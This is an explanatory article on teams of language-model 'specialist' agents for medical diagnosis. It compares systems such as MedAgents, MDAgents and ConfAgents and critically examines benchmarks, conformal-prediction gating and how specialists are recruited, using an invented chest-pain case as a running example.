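# Teams of language-model specialists for medical diagnosis: recruitment, aggregation and reliability

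## What a diagnostic team of language models is

A diagnostic team of language models is a computer system in which several copies of a language model, each instructed to act as a different kind of doctor, work on one patient's case and produce a single diagnosis. Researchers have built such systems since 2023, and most are still prototypes that answer medical exam questions. In one variant, a first model assesses the case alone, calls in specialists only when the case looks uncertain, and writes the final diagnosis after reading their findings.

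A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. If the text is a case description followed by a question, the continuation is an answer. The model a team runs on is called its base model, and many teams use the same one for every member. The members then differ only in their role prompts, short instructions placed before the case that make one copy a cardiologist and another a neurologist without changing the model itself. The role prompt in *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) begins "You are a medical expert in the domain of", followed by the name of a specialty. Some role prompts also include an instruction about the patient. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a neurologist who must pay particular attention to a wide-based gait and to an artery that did not show up on a scan.

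A copy with such a role is called a specialist agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, reserve the term "agent" for systems that work in several steps, use outside tools, keep a memory or coordinate several roles. A model that only answers a medical question once does not qualify. By that standard, the whole team is an agent system, but a single specialist may only answer once and so not qualify. The papers use "agent" for both the team and the specialist.

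Many teams also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of medical texts for passages that resemble a query and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model material it may have learned badly or never learned, but the search may not find the right passages.

### The meeting that these systems imitate

A diagnostic team of language models is modelled on the multidisciplinary team meeting, which in cancer care is also called a tumour board. *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management* (Gandamihardja, Soukup and colleagues, 2018) quotes the UK Department of Health's definition, in which people from different healthcare disciplines meet at a given time to discuss a given patient and are "each able to contribute independently to the diagnostic and treatment decisions".

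Human specialists usually judge a case more independently than specialist agents do, because each has information the others lack. The surgeon has often examined the patient, the radiologist has read the scans and the pathologist has looked at the tissue. Specialist agents usually all start from the same written case.

Real multidisciplinary meetings are also more modest than the language-model teams that imitate them tend to suggest. Gandamihardja and colleagues observed ten weekly breast cancer meetings at one London hospital, covering 346 patient reviews that lasted an average of three minutes and twenty seconds. On a five-point scale for quality of contribution, surgeons scored 4.65 and breast care nurses 1.79, and the team's coverage of patients' other illnesses scored only 1.36. In 224 of the reviews the patient had already had surgery, so the broad diagnosis was presumably no longer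 in doubt for most of them. Definitions of the meeting also differ on whether it includes diagnosis. According to *Affordances of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings as Team-Learning Activity*, Britain's National Health Service describes the meeting as one that decides on recommended treatment, whereas the Dutch Federation of Medical Specialists includes diagnosis and requires at least three different specialists.

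*Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 studies of such meetings. Recurring problems include absent disciplines and incomplete patient information, and the link between team performance and patient outcomes remains poorly understood. A software team's resemblance to a hospital meeting is therefore weak evidence that its diagnoses are right, so the software itself has to be tested.

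### From a fixed team to a team on demand

MedAgents, the system that Tang and colleagues built, sends every question through the same five steps:

1. The model sorts the question into five fields of medicine and the answer options into two, which gives seven experts.
2. The five question experts analyse the case, and the two option experts then weigh each possible answer in the light of those analyses.
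3. The model, now in the role of a medical assistant, condenses everything into one report.
4. The experts vote yes or no on the report. Each no comes with a proposed change, and the model revises the report until everyone votes yes or five rounds have passed.
5. A last prompt asks the model to pick an answer from the report.

In the fourth step, each expert votes on whether the report is consistent with its own opinions, not on a diagnosis. In one published example, the task is to choose the best long-term medication for a 23-year-old student who has monthly attacks of chest discomfort, shaking and sweating. The first report recommended two drugs, citalopram and propranolol. The cardiology and neurology experts voted no, and the revised report chose citalopram, the correct option. The psychiatry expert had voted yes on the first report, even though its own analysis had supported a third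 drug, quetiapine.

A fixed procedure does as much work on an easy question as on a hard one. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) makes the size of the team depend on the case. A moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner, labels the question as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter agent then assembles the team. A simple question goes to one primary care agent. A moderate one goes to a multidisciplinary team, whose members exchange messages over several rounds and receive feedback from the moderator when they disagree. The most complex questions pass through a chain of teams, from initial assessment to final review, and each team hands a written report to the next. The moderator assigns the label by comparing the question with a description of what makes a case complex, without first attempting an answer. The label therefore reflects how complicated the case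 looks rather than how sure the model would be of a diagnosis. These can differ, because a complicated history may point to one obvious disease.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, tied the decision to the model's uncertainty about the answer. Their starting point was cost. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, they timed one call to OpenAI's model GPT-4o at 2.1 seconds and a full MedAgents consultation at 113.4 seconds. ConfAgents has four stages, and it serves well as a reference design because it keeps apart steps that other systems run together:

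1. The main model reads the case and gives each candidate diagnosis a probability.
2. A gate uses a statistical method, conformal prediction, to turn those probabilities into a prediction set, the list of diagnoses that remain plausible, and if the list has a single entry, the main model's answer stands.
3. If the list is longer, the main model recruits specialist agents from the fields that the listed diagnoses belong to, and each specialist searches a medical manual and writes an evidence report.
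4. The main model reads the reports together with the original case and writes the final diagnosis.

In the last stage, synthesis, one model reads the specialists' reasons and draws a conclusion from them. The alternative is a tally, which counts or weights the specialists' answers without using their reasons. Zhao and colleagues explicitly contrast their method with tallying.

In *MedRoute* (2026), a general practitioner agent trained by reinforcement learning picks specialists one at a time, taking the earlier specialists' diagnoses into account. Lu and colleagues (2026) combine voting with synthesis. By default, three specialists vote to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or abstain. If they clearly agree, their vote decides the outcome, and if most abstain, the main model's first judgment stands. The main model returns to the specialists' arguments only when their votes openly conflict.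 Zhao and colleagues call the main model the "MainAgent", Lu and colleagues call it the "attending physician", and Kim and colleagues divide its work between a moderator and a separate decision-maker.

### A patient with chest pain

An invented case shows what is at stake in these design choices. A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. He has high blood pressure, and he took a long flight two days ago. His first heart tracing is inconclusive and nobody has scanned his chest yet. Four diagnoses are on the table:

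- pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs;
- aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery;
- heart attack, in which part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply;
- pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

The flight makes an embolism more likely, and the high blood pressure does the same for a dissection. Blood thinners are the standard treatment for an embolism, but they are dangerous in a dissection because blood is already forcing its way into the wall of the artery and the drugs make bleeding harder to stop. Delaying treatment is also dangerous, since an untreated embolism can kill. So a system that confuses these two diagnoses does much more harm than its error rate reflects.

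In ConfAgents, specialists would review the case if the prediction set contained both embolism and dissection. If it contained only embolism, the main model would answer alone.

### What the systems are tested on

The chest-pain case comes with its four candidates already listed, unlike a real emergency. Exam questions also list the possible answers, and they supply most of the evidence about these teams. MedQA gathers questions from professional medical exams, and its usual English test set contains 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing examination. A typical question describes a patient and offers four answers. MedBullets is smaller, with 308 questions from an online study platform that prepare students for the later parts of the same examination.

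Both sets have become easy for the best single models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) recorded top scores of 94.7% on MedQA and 89.1% on MedBullets, which leaves a team little room to show an advantage. When fourteen models answered without the answer options, their mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model graded the free-text answers, so the exact size of the drop depends partly on that grader, but grading alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Much of an exam score seems to depend on seeing the right answer among the options. Memorisation may also contribute, since the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its answer options alone. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the score.

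One response to easy tests is to keep only the hard questions. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) pooled eight medical question sets and selected from the questions that fewer than half of the models they tested answered correctly. The resulting benchmark, widely known by its earlier name MedAgentsBench, has 862 questions, including 100 from MedQA and 89 from MedBullets. Four medical students in their clinical years checked the material, and the team removed 21 questions, five of them because the official answer was wrong.

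"Hard" here means hard for ten models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, which complicates comparisons between a team and a single model. If GPT-4o's mistakes helped to select the questions, its initial score on them will be artificially low. Because its answers vary somewhat from run to run, a second attempt of any kind will probably score somewhat higher. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork on this set could therefore be due to chance.

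Hospital records are the third kind of test material, and the most widely used collection in this line of work is MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection, which contains laboratory values, medication orders, diagnosis codes and clinical notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records come from adults who entered the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. Version 2.2 covers about 180,000 hospital patients, with names removed and dates shifted. Version 3.0 extends to 2022 and, according to *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality in cardiac surgery*, covers more than 364,000 patients.

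These records come from real patients, but unlike exams they have no answer key. Trained coders assign the diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, and a single stay can carry up to 39 codes. Researchers therefore have to construct their own tests. Lu and colleagues took 2,000 discharge summaries, masked the diagnoses and asked their system to pick the true ones from a list that also contained false ones, so the candidates were again given in advance. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, when most of the test results are in, whereas the man with chest pain has only just arrived. Zhao and colleagues evaluated ConfAgents on exam questions instead of hospital records, using 100 hard and 100 ordinary questions from each of four exam sets.

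## When a case counts as uncertain enough to need a team

A team can raise accuracy only on cases that the main model would get wrong alone. On the others, it takes extra time and may replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The ideal gate would therefore select only the main model's mistakes, but nobody can be sure which answers are mistakes until the true diagnosis is known. Designers have instead mostly based the gate on how hard the case looks or how uncertain the main model is.

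A case is hard when solving it takes a lot of knowledge, or knowledge from several specialties. The model is unsure when it spreads its probability over several diagnoses, or when its answer changes after someone rewords the question. Lu and colleagues start from this sensitivity to wording, and describe complex cases as those where small changes to the prompt produce different predictions. The model is wrong when the diagnosis it ranks first is not the one the patient has.

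Two variations on the man with chest pain show that a case's complexity, the model's uncertainty and its actual errors don't always go together. Suppose he also has kidney failure and takes a dozen medicines, but a scan clearly shows a clot in a lung artery. His case is hard to manage, but the main model should easily name the embolism. Now suppose he has a dissection, but the main model gives embolism a probability of 97% because of his long flight. The case looks simple and the model is confident, so a gate based on either complexity or uncertainty would let the mistake through.

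### Asking a model how complex the case looks

MDAgents uses the moderator's complexity label to decide whether a question needs a team. Kim and colleagues' prompt defines three levels by how much specialist help a general physician would need to answer the question. The level greatly affects how long an answer takes, with an average of 14.7 seconds per question at the low level, 95.5 at the moderate level and 226 at the high level.

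To test whether the moderator chooses well, Kim and colleagues had the system solve each of 25 MedQA questions ten times at every level, which gave a success rate per level for each question. The moderator picked the level with the highest success rate with a probability of 0.81, the middle one with 0.11 and the worst one with 0.08. This is the right thing to measure because it shows whether the label leads to the procedure that works. But 25 questions are few, and the 0.81 has a spread of 0.29. Ten attempts also cannot reliably distinguish a level that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 70%, and when two levels tie for the highest rate, there is no single best level to pick.

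The second test compared the adaptive system with versions that assigned every question to the same level. On text-only questions, the adaptive system scored 81.2%, against 64.2% with every question at the low level, 71.6% at the moderate level and 65.8% at the high level. The test used 50 questions per dataset, and six of the ten datasets are text only, so these averages presumably rest on about 300 questions. The gap of almost ten points over the best fixed level is probably too large to be chance.

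The size of the gap is harder to trust. The moderator labelled 64% of the text questions as high in complexity, and on those the adaptive system and the fixed high level follow the same procedure. Nearly all of the 15-point lead over the fixed high level must therefore come from the other 36% of questions. On those, the largest team would have to score about 43 points lower than the smaller set-ups that the moderator chose. That is possible, but over-consultation would have to do a remarkable amount of harm. Prompting may explain part of the difference, since the low level came with three worked examples and the other levels had none. The fixed low level also looks oddly weak, since GPT-4 answering alone with a few worked examples averages about 72% on the same six datasets in Kim and colleagues' main results. The test supports choosing the procedure case by case, but it probably overstates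 the benefit.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether models and doctors mean the same thing by complexity. Three physicians and four language models rated 50 MedQA questions on the three-level scale. The correlation between a model's ratings and the physicians' majority view was close to zero, ranging from −0.09 to 0.11. However, the physicians hardly agreed with one another either, scoring about 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, with a confidence interval that included zero. Their ratings are therefore too inconsistent to show whether the models misjudge complexity. The low correlations do suggest that the label is best read as the moderator's guess about which procedure will suit a question rather than as a measurement of the case.

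### From probabilities to a list of plausible diagnoses

Zhao and colleagues use the main model's uncertainty instead. The obvious way to do this is to call the team whenever the probability of the leading diagnosis falls below some cut-off, say 80%. The trouble is that language models often attach high probabilities to wrong answers, so a stated 80% may not mean that the model is right 80% of the time. Conformal prediction deals with this by comparing the model's probabilities with its record on calibration cases, for which the true diagnosis is available. In ConfAgents the calculation goes as follows:

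1. The main model gives every candidate diagnosis y a probability p(y). The score of a diagnosis is 1 − p(y), so a plausible diagnosis has a low score.
2. The main model does the same for n calibration cases, and the software records the score of the true diagnosis in each. If the model gave the truth a probability of 0.90, the recorded score is 0.10. If it gave the truth only 0.03, the score is 0.97.
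3. The designer chooses α, the share of cases in which the list may miss the true diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues use 0.05.
4. The software sorts the n recorded scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 99 calibration cases, τ is the 95th smallest score.
5. For a new case, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a score of at most τ, which is the same as a probability of at least 1 − τ.
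6. If the set holds one diagnosis, the main model's answer stands. If it holds more than one, the main model calls the team.

Suppose that calibration has produced a threshold of 0.80, and that the main model assesses the man with chest pain like this:

| Diagnosis | Probability p | Score 1 − p | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Aortic dissection | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
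| Heart attack | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| Pericarditis | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The set contains embolism and dissection, so the team is called. This depends more on the probability of the second most likely diagnosis than on that of the first. If the model had given embolism 0.61 and dissection 0.19, only embolism would have reached the required 0.20, and the main model would have answered alone. It would have done so despite estimating an almost one-in-five chance of dissection, for which blood thinners are dangerous. The calculation doesn't account for that danger because α counts every missed diagnosis equally.

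A theorem guarantees that the prediction set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − α, assuming only that the cases are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). The 99 calibration scores and the still unknown score of the new patient's true diagnosis make 100 scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it does not exceed τ and the true diagnosis is in the set.

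This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the main model is often confidently wrong, its calibration scores are high, which raises the threshold and lengthens the lists. The guarantee still holds, but the team is called more often.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, checked the theorem on multiple-choice questions from eight fields and on two further question sets. They averaged the probabilities of three different language models and applied the same formula. With a target of 95%, the resulting answer sets contained the right answer in 93.0% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the subject and on how long the models had debated. They had split each question set at random into calibration and test halves, so the halves were exchangeable by design. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients can't be sure that this year's patients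 are exchangeable with them.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee applies to all prediction sets taken together, but the gate relies on it to trust only the sets with a single diagnosis, where errors can be concentrated. A set that lists all four chest-pain diagnoses cannot be wrong if the true diagnosis is among the four, so most of the errors allowed under the 5% limit may occur in the shorter sets.

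Whenever the main model answers a case alone and gets it wrong, the set for that case did not contain the true diagnosis. This happens in at most a share α of all cases, so if the main model answers a share q of cases alone, its error rate among them is at most α/q. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.40, the bound is 0.05/0.40 = 12.5%. If the model answers only one case in ten alone, the bound at the same α rises to 50%, which is too high to be useful in practice.

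Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove an exact version for problems with two possible labels, when the true label of each case arrives before the next prediction. The error rate among single-entry sets is α minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of single-entry sets. With more than two diagnoses, a set with several entries can also miss the truth, so the expression is only an upper limit on that error rate.

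Real error rates can be much lower than the bound. On the health questions that Wang and colleagues used, 20.3% of the sets had a single entry before the models debated. The bound on the error rate for those single-entry sets is about 25%, but the observed rate was 8.4%, or roughly seven wrong answers out of 83. That is still more than the 5% a reader might expect, even though the sets as a whole contained the right answer 96.3% of the time, above the guaranteed 95%. Health was the exception. In each of the other seven fields, at least 96.4% of the single-entry answers before debate were correct.

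Statisticians call this a selection problem. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among selected cases may be much lower than the nominal level. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines selection-conditional coverage, the stronger property that a gate would need. For a diagnostic team, this would mean that among the cases the main model answers alone, at least 95% of the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis. The standard threshold in ConfAgents does not provide this.

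Rare diseases raise a similar difficulty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a dissection. At α = 0.05, the sets can miss about 50 true diagnoses and still meet the target, and those 50 could include all 20 dissections. One remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately, so that the 95% applies to dissections on their own. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call this type of method Mondrian conformal prediction, and Zhao and colleagues list a version of it as future work. The method needs enough past cases of each disease. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 calibration cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted list, and the only safe set is one that contains every diagnosis.

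The theorem also does not give the man with chest pain a 95% assurance about his own case. In *Conformal prediction with local weights*, Hore and Barber (2023) give the example of patients over 50, whose coverage may be well below the average even when the average is right. They also cite a known result that when patients' features vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual, whatever the data look like, except by returning a useless set that contains everything.

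Wang and colleagues point out that, for a team that consults in rounds, the theorem covers applying the gate at a round fixed in advance. It does not automatically extend to applying the gate after every round and stopping as soon as a single diagnosis remains, because that stopping point depends on the results. Among their health questions, those that first narrowed to one answer in the third round were answered correctly only 84.6% of the time, and those that did so in the fourth only 72.7%. Each percentage rests on about a dozen questions, so these figures suggest a risk but don't measure it precisely.

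### Calibrating on similar cases

The standard method uses a fixed calibration set, but in ConfAgents, Zhao and colleagues select the questions in their collection that are closest in meaning to each new case. This is sensible because a threshold learned from skin conditions is a poor guide for chest pain. *DANCE* (2026) describes how giving more weight to similar examples can also keep unrelated answers out of the prediction set.

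But the selection breaks the symmetry that the theorem depends on. The calibration cases are chosen because they resemble the new case, which puts the new case at the centre of the group, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Guan (2019), who introduced this family of methods in *Conformal prediction with localization*, acknowledges that the test case has a special role and that exchangeability no longer holds.

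Coverage can fail in a hypothetical collection where nine in ten cases are textbook embolisms with similar wording, which the main model diagnoses confidently and usually correctly. The remaining cases are odd and don't resemble one another, and the main model gives their true diagnoses low probabilities. Standard calibration mixes the two kinds, so the odd cases push the threshold up. Calibration on neighbours uses textbook cases to set the threshold for both kinds, because an odd case has no similar odd cases. A textbook case's set still contains the true diagnosis about 95% of the time, but an odd case's threshold is far too low, so its set almost always misses the true diagnosis. Overall coverage is then about 0.9 × 95%, or 86%, even though the collection includes odd cases.

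Hore and Barber report that this problem also occurs in practice, where the simple form of similarity weighting can produce average coverage above or below the target. They also cite Guan's proof that the coverage can be arbitrarily high or low. They say this happens because the threshold suits a typical member of the neighbourhood, which may differ from the case at its centre. ConfAgents selects neighbours outright instead of weighting them by distance, but this is close enough to the simple form for the same objection to apply.

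Guan's repair treats each calibration case in turn as the new case and adjusts the level until the right share of sets contains the truth. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a recalibration step for the same purpose. Hore and Barber instead draw a random point near the new case and weight the calibration cases by their similarity to that point. The new case is then one of many that could have been near that point, which restores the average guarantee and adds an approximate one for reasonably large groups of similar patients. A designer who cares about one group in particular, such as all patients with chest pain, can more simply use the standard method with calibration cases from that group only, provided the group's definition does not depend on the new case.

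Zhao and colleagues describe no such repair, so the 95% in ConfAgents is an unproven design target. Counting how often the sets contained the right answer would show how close the system comes to that target, but their analysis of α plots accuracy and processing time instead. They do acknowledge that when the collection holds nothing comparable to a new case, the confidence estimates may be unreliable and the gate may sort the case badly. This weakness matters in diagnosis because an unfamiliar presentation is a good reason to want a second opinion.

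### Empty sets and rough probabilities

A prediction set can also be empty. If the main model did very well on the calibration cases, the threshold is low and a diagnosis needs a high probability to be included. With τ = 0.60, for instance, it needs at least 0.40, so a patient whose four diagnoses have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gets an empty set. The worked example cannot produce an empty set, because the largest of four probabilities is always at least 0.25 and the threshold of 0.80 admits any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. Empty sets occur when strong models are tested on easy material. In one of the mathematics tests that Wang and colleagues ran, the threshold fell to 0.126, so an answer needed a probability of at least 0.874. No set could then have two entries, so the average set size of 0.98 means that about 2% of the sets were empty.

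Zhao and colleagues specify what to do when the set contains one diagnosis or several, but not when it is empty. The omission could matter because a program that calls the team only when the set has more than one entry would handle the least certain cases without a team. Wang and colleagues send cases with empty sets to a human for full review. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where two labels both fit well, from novelty, where none fits. This distinction is useful in a clinic because an ambiguous set suggests which specialists to call, whereas an empty set does not and may mean that the right diagnosis is not among the candidates.

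The probabilities are often approximate. A developer who runs an open model can read them directly from its output layer, but many commercial models do not expose them. For those models, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling, though in their published prompt they ask the main model to write down a confidence for each option, adding up to 1. They are sceptical of using such self-reported confidence alone to decide which cases need a team. It is less of a problem in conformal prediction, because the threshold is calculated from the same kind of numbers. As long as the system obtains them in the same way for calibration cases and new cases, the guarantee still holds and noise affects only the size of the sets.

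That effect on size can be severe. Suppose the software asks the main model the same question ten times and uses the frequencies of its answers as probabilities. If the right diagnosis never comes up in five of the 99 calibration cases, those five score 1, which raises the threshold to 1 and puts every diagnosis in every set. The guarantee then holds trivially, and the gate calls the team for everyone. Sampling also makes individual decisions partly random. If dissection makes up a quarter of the model's answers on average, it will appear no more than once in ten answers in about 24% of runs. With a threshold of 0.80, dissection would drop out of the set in those runs, so the same man might get a team on one run but not on another.

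### What the gate achieved on exam questions

Zhao and colleagues tested the gate by removing it. The comparison below uses MedQA questions with DeepSeek-V3 as the base model, and the last row shows the result when the same model answers once on its own.

| Version | Accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with conformal gate | 75.7% | 66 s |
| Team for every case | 76.5% | 193 s |
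| Plain confidence threshold as gate | 67.8% | 110 s |
| Single model, no team | 65.7% | 7 s |

The gate cut the time by about two thirds. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of around three points either way for each figure. The times and the amount of text generated both suggest that the team saw roughly a third of the questions, which is about what we would expect from the coverage target. If the main model's first answer is wrong in 34% of cases and the sets miss the right diagnosis in no more than 5%, then in at least 29% of cases the set must contain both the wrong first choice and the right diagnosis, and all of those cases go to the team. With a less accurate main model, more cases would go to the team.

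The plain-threshold version was, surprisingly, barely more accurate than the single model, even though it called the team for more than half of the questions, judging by the time it took and the text it generated. Sending the same number of questions to the team at random should have given about 72% accuracy. So either the cut-off was poor or chance played a part, and the comparison is weak evidence about confidence thresholds in general.

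Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison, though their gate comes after a discussion and sends doubtful cases to a human. On questions where three models had ended up agreeing, the conformal gate flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers and, unnecessarily, 31.9% of the right ones. A fixed cut-off at a probability of 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones, and two cut-offs tuned on the calibration questions did about as well. Similar results are expected because, with the score 1 − p, the conformal method is itself a probability cut-off set using the calibration cases. It probably doesn't detect mistakes much better than a well-chosen threshold would. It does add the average guarantee, where exchangeability holds, and a list of the diagnoses not yet ruled out, which ConfAgents uses to decide which specialists to recruit.

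## What makes an agent a specialist, and how specialists are recruited

When the gate sends the man with chest pain to a team, the system must select which specialists to call. The "cardiologist" in such a team may be the main model under a different role prompt, another language model with a good record on similar questions, or a small model trained to read heart tracings. These agents vary greatly in how much information they can provide that the main model lacks.

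### The same model with a different role

A role prompt adds no medical knowledge beyond its own few words, because every copy of the base model has the same learned parameters. If the base model never learned that an aortic dissection can block a coronary artery and so look like a heart attack on the ECG, that fact will be missing from both the cardiologist copy and the vascular surgeon copy. But a role prompt can change which part of the shared knowledge the model uses. If the model did learn this fact but the main model's answer covered only the long flight, a copy prompted as a vascular surgeon may mention it.

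In ConfAgents, Zhao and colleagues make an agent a specialist only by inserting the name of a field into two of its prompts. The agent uses one to write three search questions from the perspective of that field, and the other to analyze the passages that the search returned. The last prompt, which the agent uses to pick an answer, doesn't include a specialty. The specialists therefore probably differ mainly in what they look up, and most of the new information in their reports should come from the medical manual.

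A comparison by Lu and colleagues suggests that the roles themselves may add little. In their system, CAMP, each specialist has its own role and judges every candidate diagnosis. A competing method gives several agents the same prompt, with no specialty, and takes a majority vote. With Llama-3.1-70B as the base model, the identical agents found exactly the right set of diagnoses in 66.6% of cases, compared with 67.1% for CAMP and 44.3% for a single call. Diversity is unlikely to explain the identical agents' advantage over the single call, because every call ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output almost repeatable. The wording of the prompt is a more likely explanation. The identical agents are instructed to decide on every candidate and reject those with weak evidence, whereas the prompt for the single call only requests a list of supported diagnoses.

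The results were different with two other open models. Lu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which falls when a system misses true diagnoses or accepts false ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, the identical agents scored 74.0, a single call 75.8 and CAMP 82.2. With Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 78.2, 81.1 and 85.1. CAMP clearly scored higher than the identical agents, but it also lets specialists abstain and has the main model settle their conflicts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the roles from the effects of those features.

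### A different model, chosen for its record

A separately trained language model may know things that the main model doesn't, because it learned from different data. EMRC, the system that Bao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making*, recruits from a pool of thirteen open models according to their past results:

1. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, sorts 1,272 MedQA questions into nine hospital departments and three levels of difficulty.
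2. Every model in the pool answers these questions, and the software records its accuracy for each department and for each level. The result is an expertise table.
3. When a new question arrives, the pool model that was best at the sorting task names its department and level.
4. Each model's score for the question is 0.7 times its accuracy in that department plus 0.3 times its accuracy at that level. The four models with the highest scores join the team.

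A model that scores 80% in internal medicine and 70% on moderate questions would be rated 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77 for a moderate question in internal medicine. EMRC combines this measured strength with role-play by also giving the recruited models a prompt that names the department.

The table is too coarse for EMRC to distinguish a model that is good at cardiology from one that is good at lung medicine. It has no column for either, so the man with chest pain would probably count as an internal medicine case. The table is also noisy. The nine departments average about 141 of the 1,272 questions each, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 141 questions has a standard error of nearly four points. In one published example, EMRC recruited the fourth-ranked model, which scored 70.10, but not the fifth, which scored 69.74.

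Despite this, the table seems to help. Bao and colleagues changed only the way the system picked its models. They used 818 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 655 questions from Israel's licensing exams for medical specialists.

| Four models chosen | MMLU-Pro health | Israeli exams |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| for best overall accuracy | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| for the question's department and level | 74.5% | 71.9% |

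Most of the improvement over random choice comes from leaving out weak models. Matching the models to the question added another five points on MMLU-Pro and four on the Israeli exams. This is some of the clearest evidence that recruitment can improve accuracy, but it concerns models with different knowledge, so it doesn't carry over to a team that uses one base model for every role.

### A model trained on one kind of data

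An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, contains information that a written case may leave out. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which combines a general language model with two small models trained for cardiology. One writes a diagnostic text from an image of an ECG, and was trained on 10,000 tracings that experts had interpreted. The other writes a diagnostic text from the written measurements of a heart ultrasound, and was trained on 10,400 reports. The system recruits the ECG model when the patient's record contains a tracing and the task concerns the heart.

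For the man with chest pain, a copy of the main model given the role of cardiologist can read in the notes that the first ECG tracing was inconclusive, but it can't examine the tracing. The ECG model gets the tracing itself and might detect a pattern that the notes don't mention. Neither agent can report what a chest scan would show, because nobody has done one yet.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 613 cases from 514 heart patients. The three tasks were to predict whether a patient would enter hospital within 180 days, whether the reason would be heart failure, and whether a future stay would last six days or more. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.671. Adding the ECG model raised this to 0.734, adding the ultrasound model instead raised it to 0.752, and adding both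 raised it to 0.798.

Some of that gain may come from the additional data instead of the training. The ultrasound model takes text as input, which GPT-4o can also read, so how much the model adds depends on whether GPT-4o had the same report when it worked alone. A comparison with MedAgents, the team of role-prompted experts, is more informative because Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same inputs. MedAgents averaged 0.755, about 0.04 lower. The two systems also differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that training on tracings and reports adds something that a role prompt does not. None of the three tasks is to identify the patient's current disease, so the evidence for diagnosis is indirect.

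### Recruiting from the list of remaining diagnoses

ConfAgents bases its team on the diagnoses that remain in the prediction set. The main model lists the medical fields each diagnosis belongs to, and the system creates one agent per field, so two diagnoses from the same field share an agent.

The set for the man with chest pain contained pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection. If the main model assigns embolism to lung medicine and dissection to vascular surgery, those two specialists form the team. No agent is assigned to heart attack, because the main model gave it a probability of 0.15 and the threshold was 0.20. If the man is having a heart attack, the team must choose between two wrong diagnoses. The main model's first assessment thus determines whether the system calls specialists and for which diseases, even though it calls them because that assessment looked unreliable.

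Two details make the problem less severe. Medical fields overlap, so the main model might also assign dissection to cardiology, and the cardiologist would be well placed to think of a heart attack. The published prompts also ask every specialist to evaluate all the answer options, including those that the gate removed. But Zhao and colleagues' description of the method has each specialist investigate an assigned hypothesis, so a developer who builds the system from that description would lose this second check on the removed options.

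It is an open question whether the rule picks useful specialists. Zhao and colleagues removed the gate and the repeated searches in separate tests, but they didn't replace the recruited specialists with others.

### Choosing specialists for the whole case

CAMP chooses specialists based on the patient's notes as well as the candidate diagnoses. The main model sums up the key clinical issues in one or two sentences, then recruits exactly three specialists. It writes a role for each specialist instead of picking from a fixed list, and adds one sentence about the evidence to prioritise. In one published case, a 65-year-old man became unsteady on his feet after drinking vodka during the night, and a scan did not show one of the arteries to his brain. CAMP recruited a neurologist, a vascular surgeon and an addiction specialist.

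For the man with chest pain, this rule could bring in a cardiologist even if the main model had rated a heart attack as unlikely. A focus sentence about comparing the blood pressure in both arms could help a specialist recognise a dissection, because a large difference is one of its signs. But a focus sentence about the long flight would pass the main model's provisional diagnosis of an embolism to the specialist that is supposed to check it.

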